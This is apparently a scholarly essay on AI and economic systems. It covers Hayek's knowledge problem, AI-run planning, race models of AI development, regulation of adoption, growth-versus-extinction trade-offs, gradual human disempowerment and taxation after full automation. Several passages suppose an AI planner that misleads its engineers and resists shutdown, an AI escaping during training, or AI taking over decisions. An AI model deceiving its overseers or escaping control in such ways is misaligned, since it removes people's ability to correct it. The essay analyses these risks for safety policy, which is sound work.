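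In 1945 Friedrich Hayek asked how the planner could find out the numbers in A and d. A shipper knows which lorry is returning half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which customers would accept a substitute. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs his argument as a claim that such knowledge is scattered, specific to particular situations and often changes too fast for anyone to collect and use it centrally. Some of it is also tacit, meaning that people can act on it without being able to put it into words. Prices let others respond to this knowledge without having it themselves. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) favours planning and considers the computing problem solved, but it accepts that Hayek's objection is still valid.

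### Whether AI removes the problem

The Chinese legal scholar Feng Xiang made the boldest claim in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* (2018). He argued that AI which processes huge amounts of information through constant feedback offers the first real alternative to market signals, so a planned economy could finally work. O'Neill and colleagues say only that the limit on computation "might no longer apply", and that advanced AI might understand human needs better than present institutions do. The point about computation answers an objection that Hayek did not consider the main one. The point about needs does address Hayek's argument, but only for consumers' needs, and it leaves open how the planner would learn what each workshop can produce.

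*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) explains more precisely how AI could weaken Hayek's objection. In its model, local managers run parts of a business, such as cafes in a chain, and a headquarters coordinates them. If only the managers can hold local knowledge, the business creates more value when they also own the cafes, which is Hayek's conclusion. But AI can move much of that knowledge to headquarters by learning from sales records and records of how experts work.

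Once the knowledge can move, the result depends on two quantities. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and a manager working alone could realise a share α of that value. With two managers, central ownership is certainly better if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination must raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent. With N managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K cafes, the condition becomes

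λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafes and the same α, the threshold falls from about 2.5 when headquarters can follow five cafes to about 1.24 when it can follow all ten. An AI system that can take in more reports therefore makes central control worthwhile in more cases.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers took over deciding what each store would stock. But both companies bought their supplies at market prices and would have lost customers if they had planned badly, whereas a national planner would have neither guide. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about socialism. He adds that knowledge can also move from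 the centre to local businesses, since a restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand as well as a chain's head office does.

Whether AI can absorb tacit knowledge is disputed. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports one argument that language models can acquire it in their internal structure. It also reports Collins and Thorne's reply that scientists decide which papers to take seriously through conversations in small groups of experts, which the models cannot currently access.

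Another objection to planning is that markets discover things nobody yet knows. Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that computation cannot replace competition as a process of discovery, and Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that abolishing markets abolishes entrepreneurs, whom AI cannot recreate. These arguments are convincing for software that only analyses past records, but less so for AI that could do all of an entrepreneur's thinking, since a planner could set thousands of copies to work on new products. Someone would still have to decide which failing projects to stop funding, and an entrepreneur who has lost her own money stops sooner than a ministry that has announced a target.

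Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with a market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. He scored each on losses such as unmet demand, inequality and corruption. The planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31, but he warns that his design helped the planner. Only the planner could use the table of what each industry needs from the others. In a representative run, 40.7 per cent of sectors had no firm, and the program fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. The result shows that the software works, but it is weak evidence about real economies.

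### Stopping a planner and controlling its owners

Even a planner with all the knowledge it needed might not be safe. Suppose an AI system allocates a country's food, fuel and medicine, and engineers discover that it has been misleading them. Switching it off would interrupt supplies, and the wholesalers who could once have taken over are gone. An official who is unsure of the evidence has a strong reason to wait, so the arrangement does badly on the fourth safety task. The country could reduce the problem by keeping reserves and a simpler backup system, or by using separate regional planners that it could stop one at a time, but each option gives up some of the coordination that made planning attractive.

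O'Neill and colleagues propose an AI system that would be easier to stop, because shops would stay open if people ignored it. It would offer a range of policies, and citizens would discuss them and choose by direct democracy. Citizens would still need to notice when the system had left out a good option, and they may lose that ability. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which sufficiently accurate AI advice can lead people to stop learning, until the general knowledge they share disappears.

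The sixth task, leaving no owner with unchecked power, is harder still for a planner. Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that power tends to be dispersed while useful knowledge is in human heads, and can become concentrated when that knowledge moves into machines. In a planned economy, whoever controls the planner would control that knowledge and hold both of the powers that Friedman wanted to keep apart. Feng welcomes state control. He compares the most advanced AI to nuclear and biochemical weapons and says that only a strong and stable state can keep society safe from it, but his essay does not explain who would restrain that state.

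Michael Bennett and Sean Welsh replied to him in Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?*, pointing to the surveillance that AI already makes possible in China. Their description of AI as a mimic that fails whenever something unusual happens is now dated. Their argument about mistakes has held up better. When many people try different things, others can copy what works and drop what does not, whereas a single planner imposes its errors on everyone.

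The case for spreading control among many people has an important exception. If one person's failure could destroy everyone, it is better for fewer people to have the chance to fail. This supports strict control over the most dangerous AI models, and perhaps a single owner for them, but not central control of bread or housing, where mistakes are local and recoverable. A government could nationalise frontier AI and leave the rest of the economy to markets.

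Private companies could also fail the sixth task. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) warns that even well-meant centralisation has economic and political drawbacks, and notes that Alphabet and Microsoft are themselves in the business of centralising information. If AI favours large headquarters, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, a market economy could end up with a few unelected corporate planners.

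O'Neill and colleagues want a different economy in place before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they expect the present one to produce a dangerous version. A planned economy that depends on AGI would also come too late to solve this problem, because it cannot protect anyone while companies are still building the technology.

### AI as the next stage of capitalism

In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) sees no need for a new economic system. He builds on Joseph Schumpeter's account of capitalism as creative destruction, in which new products and firms keep displacing old ones. He regards AI as the latest wave of this process, after mechanisation, electricity and computers, and so as a continuation of capitalism's own evolution. He expects it to raise output and therefore tax revenue, which governments could spend on public goods, possibly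 including a safety regulator.

O'Neill and colleagues could accept most of this description because they also see continuity, but it alarms them, whereas it reassures Zeytoon-Nejad. Zeytoon-Nejad reasons that earlier technologies caused disruption and then brought gains that far outweighed it. Those gains came partly because people could correct mistakes. When a company failed, a better one took its customers. This record is good evidence about jobs and prices, but much weaker evidence about a failure that nobody survives or one that leaves people unable to correct the next.

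He mainly discusses the dangers of lost jobs, inequality and concentrated markets, and his recommendations address these. He wants governments to encourage innovation, invest in education and training, help workers adapt, keep markets competitive and strengthen institutions. Retraining and unemployment insurance would help with the fifth safety task as long as employers still need people, and competition policy would help with the sixth. None of his five recommendations would let anyone halt an AI training run, unless the stronger institutions included a regulator with that power.

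He also cautions that excessive restrictions on AI would slow productivity growth and lower living standards. This harm is real, since a delayed system might have found a cure. But a government that gave full weight to his caution and little to the risk of catastrophe would set any cap on computing power too high to restrict anyone.

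## Formal models of races, regulation and growth against risk

A government considering a cap on computing power has to decide how much growth to give up for how much safety. It also has to judge whether developers would cut corners to beat each other whatever it decided. Formal models of these questions show which assumptions, including some about ownership, lead to which conclusions. They can't show how dangerous AI is, because the modellers choose the most important numbers themselves.

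### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

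A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The spread of capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point in a contest where capabilities differ by up to ten. If μ is 0.1, differences in precautions can affect who wins far more than differences in capability.

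In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team expects to gain εse/μ. Against this, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster if it wins. Since it wins with probability 1/n, this costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

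se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(n·e).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, teams in a two-team race choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. In a five-team race they choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, teams choose complete safety in the two-team race and 0.4 in the five-team race.

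The teams themselves lose by racing. At e = 1, each of two teams has an even chance of winning, and the winner's AI has an even chance of working, so each team expects a payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5. Neither will choose it alone, because the other would gain by choosing less safety. Both would therefore benefit from an enforced safety rule.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows every capability, the leading team wins, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With any less caution it would take needless risks, and with any more the second team would find it worthwhile to cut safety and overtake.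 For μ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because the harm comes from competitors learning who is ahead. The model contains no overseer, so this result doesn't conflict with the third safety task, giving overseers true information. A regulator who received test results in confidence could still use them to stop a dangerous release. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how risky their choices are, so it leaves out the possibility that better evidence of danger would make them more careful.

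Adding teams can make disaster less likely. When each team knows only its own capability, μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### What a change of owner does to the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume nothing about who owns the teams, which could be companies, ministries or universities. Ownership can still matter, because a merger reduces the number of teams (n) and shared ownership reduces the enmity between them (e). In the version without information, safety depends only on the product n·e, so reducing e works just as well as reducing n.

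Suppose two companies with e = 1 each give the other a third of their shares. Each now receives two thirds of the gains if it wins and one third if the other does. The rival's success is then worth half as much to each company as its own, so e falls to 0.5 and the safety level rises from 0.5 to 1. The exchange removes the danger in this model, but a competition authority might well forbid it.

A public fund that owned half of every AI company would also have little reason to prefer one winner over another. But managers choose the safety level, so the fund would reduce enmity only if it had voting rights and used them. Turning five companies into five cooperatives would leave the number of competitors, n, at five. The cooperatives' members might care less about losing than investors do, or they might care just as much because they think their rivals are reckless.

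An enmity (e) of 1 may describe a company's financial incentives, even though few people would mind a rival's success as much as a disaster that might kill them. If shareholders lose their whole investment whether a rival wins or their own AI causes a disaster, the two outcomes cost them the same. A law that made owners pay for harm beyond the value of the company would make disaster worse for them than defeat, and so reduce e without changing who owned the company.

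In the model, a team with no rivals chooses complete safety, because rivalry is the only reason for haste that the model includes. A real monopolist might want revenue sooner, and a minister might want a success before an election. The model can therefore support the claim that fewer racers are safer, but it does not show that a single team, such as a national or international project, would be careful.

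### Rival states

A country that changes its economic system still faces competition from other countries. Suppose five companies at home compete with one project abroad, all with e = 1 and μ = 1. If the government nationalises and merges the five companies, n falls from six to two and the safety level rises from 0.17 to 0.5. That is a large improvement, but the chance of disaster is still 50%, and no change of ownership at home can reduce n to one.

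Enmity may rise at the same time. Companies that compete for customers might have an enmity of 0.3, while two governments that fear each other's armies might have an enmity of 1. Six such companies would choose a safety level of 0.56, and the two governments would choose 0.5. On these invented numbers, nationalisation makes the race slightly more dangerous, even though it removes four competitors.

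Institutional reform faces the same objection. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, observe that even if the United States solved the race at home, the solution would fail without cooperation from China and others. A domestic policy can also reduce safety by shrinking the leader's lead. When everyone knows who is ahead, a leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.4. The safety level falls to 0.2 if the lead is halved, whether by paperwork with no safety value or by engineers emigrating after an expropriation.

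A supporter of public ownership can reply that two governments could reach an agreement more easily than six developers, and that a public laboratory has no shareholders to lobby against one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing to move away from the equilibrium together. But governments can also sign treaties that bind private companies, so the case for nationalisation depends on whether it makes a treaty easier to negotiate and check, which the model does not cover.

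### Why private firms adopt too early

In the race, developers hurry because of rivals, but firms may also hurry when they have none. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows this with a model of how an economy adopts a new technology. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one whose output grows faster but which may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to go back to the old technology, and the damage will continue.

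Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one slightly lowers the chance that it is. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent initial chance that the technology is disastrous and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years before the disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 per cent. Waiting has value because society can learn about the risk before it commits itself.

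A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > pλk × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate extra output. Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, p is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it strikes if one is coming, and k is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The brackets contain what society would lose afterwards, which depends on the damage D, the growth rates g_O and g_N, and the discount rate ρ.

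A private firm makes the same calculation with B in place of D, where B is the part of the damage that the firm bears. Because B is smaller, the firm switches sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman suppose in one example that B is the square root of D. If the damage in a sector would be four times the new technology's output, the firm bears half of it. With their other numbers and the new technology growing at 2.6 per cent a year, the planner would wait about 40 years and the firm about 29. The difference comes from the externality and not from a race, because each sector contains only one firm.

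When potential damage is large, a technology's faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The planner takes about 40 years to let every sector adopt a technology that grows at 2.6 per cent, but almost 60 for one that grows at 3.8 per cent. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay is a small loss compared with the long future in which everyone can enjoy it. Restrictions on AI slow productivity growth in this model, as Zeytoon-Nejad warns, but that alone doesn't make them a mistake. The result reverses when damage is small compared with the benefits.

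A tax on using the new technology could correct firms' choices if the government set a different rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms in that sector ignore. A single rate may fail. Suppose a social media company would cause damage of 5 but bear only 1.2 of it, while an accounting firm would cause damage of 2 and bear 1.9. The planner would let the accounting firm switch first. Under any uniform tax, the social media company still switches first because it bears less damage itself, and a tax high enough to hold it back holds the accounting firm back even longer.

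A government can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology by restricting its use. Under what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, it bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and lets the others choose freely. They prove that some version of the sandbox always improves on no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage. Combining it with a uniform tax generally works better still. The sandbox and the tax are both institutional reforms that do not require state ownership.

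The regulator does need to know roughly which sectors could do the most harm, and it needs the political strength to delay adoption there for decades. The model also covers the use of AI, not its development. An AI system that escaped during training would harm people before any sector had adopted it, so restricting its use in hospitals or social media would come too late. The model also assumes that the arrival of the disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors adopt AI, so society learns as much by watching as by using it. If early use in a few sectors taught people how to prevent misuse, some experimentation would be worth its risk.

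The planner in the model is a standard for measuring mistakes, so comparing it with the firms does not compare central planning with capitalism. It is assumed to know the damage in every sector and to care about everyone, which is true of no actual ministry. An official who ran a state industry and bore only part of the damage would also switch too early, for the same reason as the firm. Public ownership helps in this model only if it brings B closer to D than a tax or a restriction would. Acemoglu and Lensman note that many misuses of AI depend on market structure, and they leave that subject to later research.

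### How much risk faster growth is worth

Suppose that a society could use AI to grow much faster, at the price of a small yearly chance of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long it should continue. Let g be the extra growth each year and h the yearly chance of extinction. Society should keep going until

v(c) = g/h,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption c. A year of life is worth about $250,000 in the United States and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar.

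How fast v rises depends on η, which in the discounting formula measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Economists also use η to measure aversion to risk. Jones takes g to be 10 per cent and h to be 1 per cent, so society should stop when v reaches 10. With η = 1 and today's consumption set to 1, v is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years, with a 33 per cent chance of extinction along the way.

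With η = 2, v is 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when people are only 57 per cent richer. Society then stops using the AI after four and a half years and accepts a 4 per cent chance of extinction. With η = 3, it accepts 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/h is 5, already below v's starting value of 6, and society should not use the AI at all in any of these cases. Jones chose both risk figures for illustration, so the results mainly show how much the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

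When η is above 1, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount to welfare through consumption, so explosive growth does little to justify the risk. But if AI also cured diseases, it would save lives as well as risk them, and Jones finds that large reductions in mortality can justify large existential risks. The case for fast development is therefore stronger when it rests on medical progress rather than GDP growth.

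Growiec and Prettner reach more cautious conclusions. They define transformative AI more strictly than Karnofsky did, as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps: such AI arrives (p1), it takes over the main decisions (p2), and its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p3) or come to do so later without anyone being able to correct them (p4). The chance of doom is then

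p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4.

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the result is 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner don't claim to know the true figures. They ask how large a risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for growth of 30 per cent a year, compared with 1.75 per cent without an AI takeover.

Their preferred numbers are η = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent. If misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately, the planner would accept a risk of at most 0.28 per cent. With η = 1 the limit would be 45 per cent, and with η = 2 about 0.001 per cent. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p)W_A = W_0, where p is the risk, W_0 is welfare without the AI and W_A is welfare if everything goes well. The acceptable risk is therefore p = 1 − W_0/W_A. A limit of 0.28 per cent means that ordinary growth provides 99.72 per cent of the welfare of the best possible AI future.

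Many people would reject that premise, especially those who are poor or ill now. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might lower the risk of death from other causes, but reply that it could also raise it, for example by designing pathogens. They also argue that extinction is a different kind of loss from individual deaths. People can accept some danger to themselves because others will survive and have children, but nothing makes up for the loss of everyone.

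Their results also complicate the link between patience and caution in Venkatesh's argument about discounting. A patient planner is more cautious if extinction would come late. With η = 1.5 and 30 per cent growth, a planner who discounts at 5 per cent would accept certain extinction if it were at least 118 years away, while one who discounts at 1 per cent would require at least 613 years. But if the danger is immediate and η is 1, the patient planner accepts a 69 per cent risk and the impatient one 34 per cent, because the wealth that survivors would enjoy for centuries also counts for more.

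### What safety is worth paying for

The value people put on their own lives gives a rough idea of how much a society should spend on safety. Jones uses $10 million as a typical American value for a life, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption. Cutting the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point would still be worth $10,000 a person. These figures leave out any benefit to future generations.

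Growiec and Prettner find even larger sums. With η = 1, their planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The planner would give up about a quarter to remove a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction together with a 1 per cent chance that AI becomes lethal after 50 years. By comparison, they cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

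These amounts measure what safety would be worth if money could buy it completely. They do not measure how much risk the next billion dollars would remove, and a society that spent a quarter of its income on ineffective research would be poorer and no safer. But the difference between the sums is so large that more safety spending would be worthwhile even if it were thousands of times less effective than the calculation assumes. A government could raise the money as well by taxing AI companies as by owning them.

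Cowen and Venkatesh disagree about whether growth makes extinction more or less likely, and the same reasoning bears on that question. Growiec and Prettner describe a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which the yearly risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is consumption, H is the stock of things that protect people, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. Growth raises consumption, which increases the risk. But as people get richer, they value their lives more and spend more on protection, so the risk rises at first and later falls.

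If this is right, a rich society might be wise to use growth to get out of the dangerous period rather than remain in it, which favours Cowen. But the risk falls only if somebody pays for the protection, and Growiec and Prettner add that a failure to coordinate could prevent this, which was Venkatesh's point about public goods. In the simple case where ε and β are both 1, the risk falls only if protection grows faster than consumption. Post-growth economists could accept this condition too, and would add that slower growth in consumption makes it easier to meet.

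### Who takes the gamble

In Jones's calculation everyone becomes richer at the same rate. If a few people own the AI, they may want to continue when others would stop. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and consumption would grow by 20 per cent a year for a shareholder and 3 per cent for a worker. The worker's ratio of growth to risk, g/h, is 3, well below the 6 at which an average American values a year of life, so she would stop at once. A shareholder who starts with average consumption would continue, because his g/h is 20.

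Owners are usually richer than average, though, and the rich have more to lose. Someone who consumes ten times the average values a year of life at 8.3 years of consumption if η is 1, but at 69 if η is 2. In the second case, even the shareholder should want to stop. The mathematics therefore does not show that private owners must be reckless. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the few people who will decide, whether chief executives or political leaders, are unusually willing to accept existential risk and may feel forced to by competition or geopolitics. They base this suspicion on watching public figures, not on measurement, and it applies to state projects as much as to companies.

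Spreading ownership could make the decision fairer and more democratic, but it could also make the electorate less cautious. If a public stake raised the worker's gain from 3 per cent a year to 10, her g/h would rise from 3 to 10, and she too would vote to continue, accepting the risk for the same reason as the owners. A payment that did not depend on how fast AI developed would avoid this effect.

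None of these models compares capitalism with another economic system. Jones's model and Growiec and Prettner's model each have a single decision-maker choose on everyone's behalf, so companies never compete and nobody has to enforce the choice. Work on distribution after full automation can also leave institutions open. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) deliberately leave the structure of markets unspecified. To compare systems, a modeller would have to let the economic system affect the number of racers, their enmity, the share of the damage that decision-makers bear and how the gains are divided. Nationalisation might reduce the number of racers but increase their enmity, and the equations give no reason to expect either effect to be larger.

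## Economic analysis of a world that no longer needs human labour

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose their influence even if no AI system seized power and no developer cut its safety tests to get ahead. Companies, governments and consumers would only have to keep choosing AI over people for one job after another.

### Why markets serve people

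Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work to supply it, and because her own job pays her. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. People can influence this economy deliberately, by striking or boycotting, but most of their influence is unplanned. To earn revenue and hire staff, companies have to make things people will buy and offer terms workers will accept.

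Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI that did almost all cognitive work better and more cheaply would leave them few other tasks to move to. Firms would have strong reasons to use it. They could copy it in minutes, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and a company that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose customers to a faster one. The shift away from human labour could start before the AI was ready, because a student who expects software to do a job has less reason to spend years training for it.

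The argument relies on competition among companies that use AI, as when two haulage companies both replace their dispatchers with it. This competition would continue even if a single, very careful developer supplied the whole world.

Wages might give no early warning that AI is about to replace human labour. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI does part of the work, then collapse shortly before AI can do all of it.

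People could remain comfortable, or even get richer, while directing an ever smaller share of spending and investment. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### Restoring an income or restoring a share

Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers earn 60. AI raises output to 300, but labour's share falls to 10 per cent, so workers earn 30, half their old income. The government could transfer 10 per cent of output to them, which would restore their old income, or 50 per cent, which would restore their old share of output.

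| | Workers' income | Share of output | Part that comes from the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 60% | none |
| After AI, no transfer | 30 | 10% | none |
| Transfer of 10% of output | 60 | 20% | half |
| Transfer of 50% of output | 180 | 60% | five sixths |

The smaller transfer keeps workers' income at 60 but doesn't fully compensate them, because everyone else now has 240 to spend, up from 40. If the supply of land is fixed and everybody spends the same fraction of income on it, workers' share of the land falls from 60 per cent to 20. Companies will also design more of their products for the people with the other 80 per cent of the money, and politicians will seek donations from them.

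The larger transfer protects workers' influence better while it lasts, because it keeps their weight as customers and donors. But it also makes them more dependent on the government. Before AI, all their income came from employers, who would lose output if they walked out. Afterwards, 150 of their 180 in income comes from the government, which would lose nothing if they walked out. Neither transfer gives recipients a way to stop the government from cutting it.

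### How the loss spreads to the state and culture

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to respond more to their citizens. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to keep the police and army content, because their members can refuse to fire on a crowd.

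If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Elections might continue, but ministers would depend on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. Surveillance could stop a protest before it grew large.

States that live on oil revenue are the nearest existing example of governments that need little work or tax from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes this comparison but overstates it by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent much of the oil money on subsidies and public jobs. But their citizens have little say over who rules them, which suggests that a state can pay people well without giving them power. Norway has had oil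 for decades and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. No country yet has a government that needs almost nobody's work or taxes.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a harmful idea could survive without a healthy human community. Culture also shapes what people want and vote for, so companies that profit from automation would have reason to spend money making it seem natural to hand over more decisions.

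These connections make the economic problem harder to solve from outside the economy. A government that redistributes AI profits may correct the economy, but people then depend on that government just as its reasons to serve them are weakening. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

### Who would receive the income

Which transfers would keep working as automation advanced? Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in a model where output is

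Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human cognitive work, and AI is software. Machines and instructions are of little use without each other. The function G describes whether people and software also need each other, or whether software can replace people.

Income in this model goes to whatever is essential and scarce. If some essential tasks still require people, cheap AI makes everything else abundant and human work becomes the bottleneck. Labour then keeps a stable share of income, and inequality rises temporarily but eventually falls back towards its earlier level. If AI can do every essential task, neither human work nor software is a bottleneck, because anyone with a spare computer can run another copy of the software. The share of income that goes to computers, robots and other physical capital then approaches 100 per cent.

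That would matter less if everyone owned similar amounts of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares.

A token tax, which charges for AI use by the amount of text or other content generated, would help only for a time. Suppose software's share of income falls to 2 per cent while physical capital's rises to 97 per cent. A 50 per cent tax on software income would then raise 1 per cent of output, while the same tax on income from physical capital would raise more than 48 per cent.

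Growiec and colleagues find two policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the ownership of capital. The other is a universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, if a tax on capital pays for it and it rises with capital income. A fixed payment would soon become trivial relative to the economy. If output grew at 10 per cent a year, a payment worth 10 per cent of output today would be worth less than 4 per cent of output after ten years. Owners of capital would have an incentive to lobby for slower increases in the payment.

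In the extreme case, the state could either divide all physical capital equally, or leave it with its owners, tax the returns at 100 per cent and share out the proceeds equally. Incomes would be the same either way, but under the tax a small group would still own the machines and decide what they did. The model tracks ownership and income but not political influence. It also contains no estimates for a real economy, and its policy comparison assumes that AI does not take over.

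In a country without its own AI industry, much of the income from AI may go to foreign owners whom the government cannot easily tax. Growiec and colleagues note that the country's citizens would then be no better off than if autonomous AI systems kept the money. International coordination would help, because a government that taxed capital when others did not would give owners a reason to move it abroad.

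### What governments could tax

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out how a government could raise the money. In their model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

s/(1 + εs),

where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, an illustrative figure, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when labour earns 60 per cent, and 9.5 per cent when labour earns 10 per cent. In the example where output triples, 9.5 per cent is about 29. That would still cover a government that collected 25 out of 100 before AI, roughly what US governments collect today, but only at a tax rate of 95 per cent on wages. It would come nowhere near the 150 needed to restore labour's old share.

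Korinek and Lockwood would start with a tax on consumption. A constant consumption tax of 25 per cent has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent levy on existing wealth, so it reaches the owners of capital without discouraging them from saving. However, it does not fully protect other people's influence over the economy. An owner who spends 1 per cent of her fortune and reinvests the rest pays tax only on the 1 per cent, and she can use the rest to decide what the economy builds.

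A consumption tax would also raise too little if AI systems, or owners with more money than they could ever spend, reinvested nearly everything. The government would then have to tax AI capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year. If people are less willing to put off consumption and AI capital grows quickly, it is about 11 per cent.

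Both rates maximise what people consume over time, and under either the AI would still direct most of the economy's resources. The calculation also assumes that a government is able and willing to collect from an entity that owns all the capital, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. According to the editor's note to *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek holds an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

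### Whether recipients could defend what they receive

Economists mostly compare these policies by their cost and their effect on inequality. For safety, it matters at least as much whether the people who benefit could protect those benefits once they had no labour to withhold.

Cash payments are the easiest to cut. A government can erode a basic income by letting it rise more slowly than the economy for twenty years, without any single decision that would bring people onto the streets. The recipients' main defence is the vote, which can be a strong one. Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians in rich democracies are often afraid to cut their pensions. But workers, whom the government needs, also have a stake in pensions, because their parents receive them and they expect to receive them too. Under full automation, the government would need almost nobody's labour, so people living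 on a basic income would have almost no such allies.

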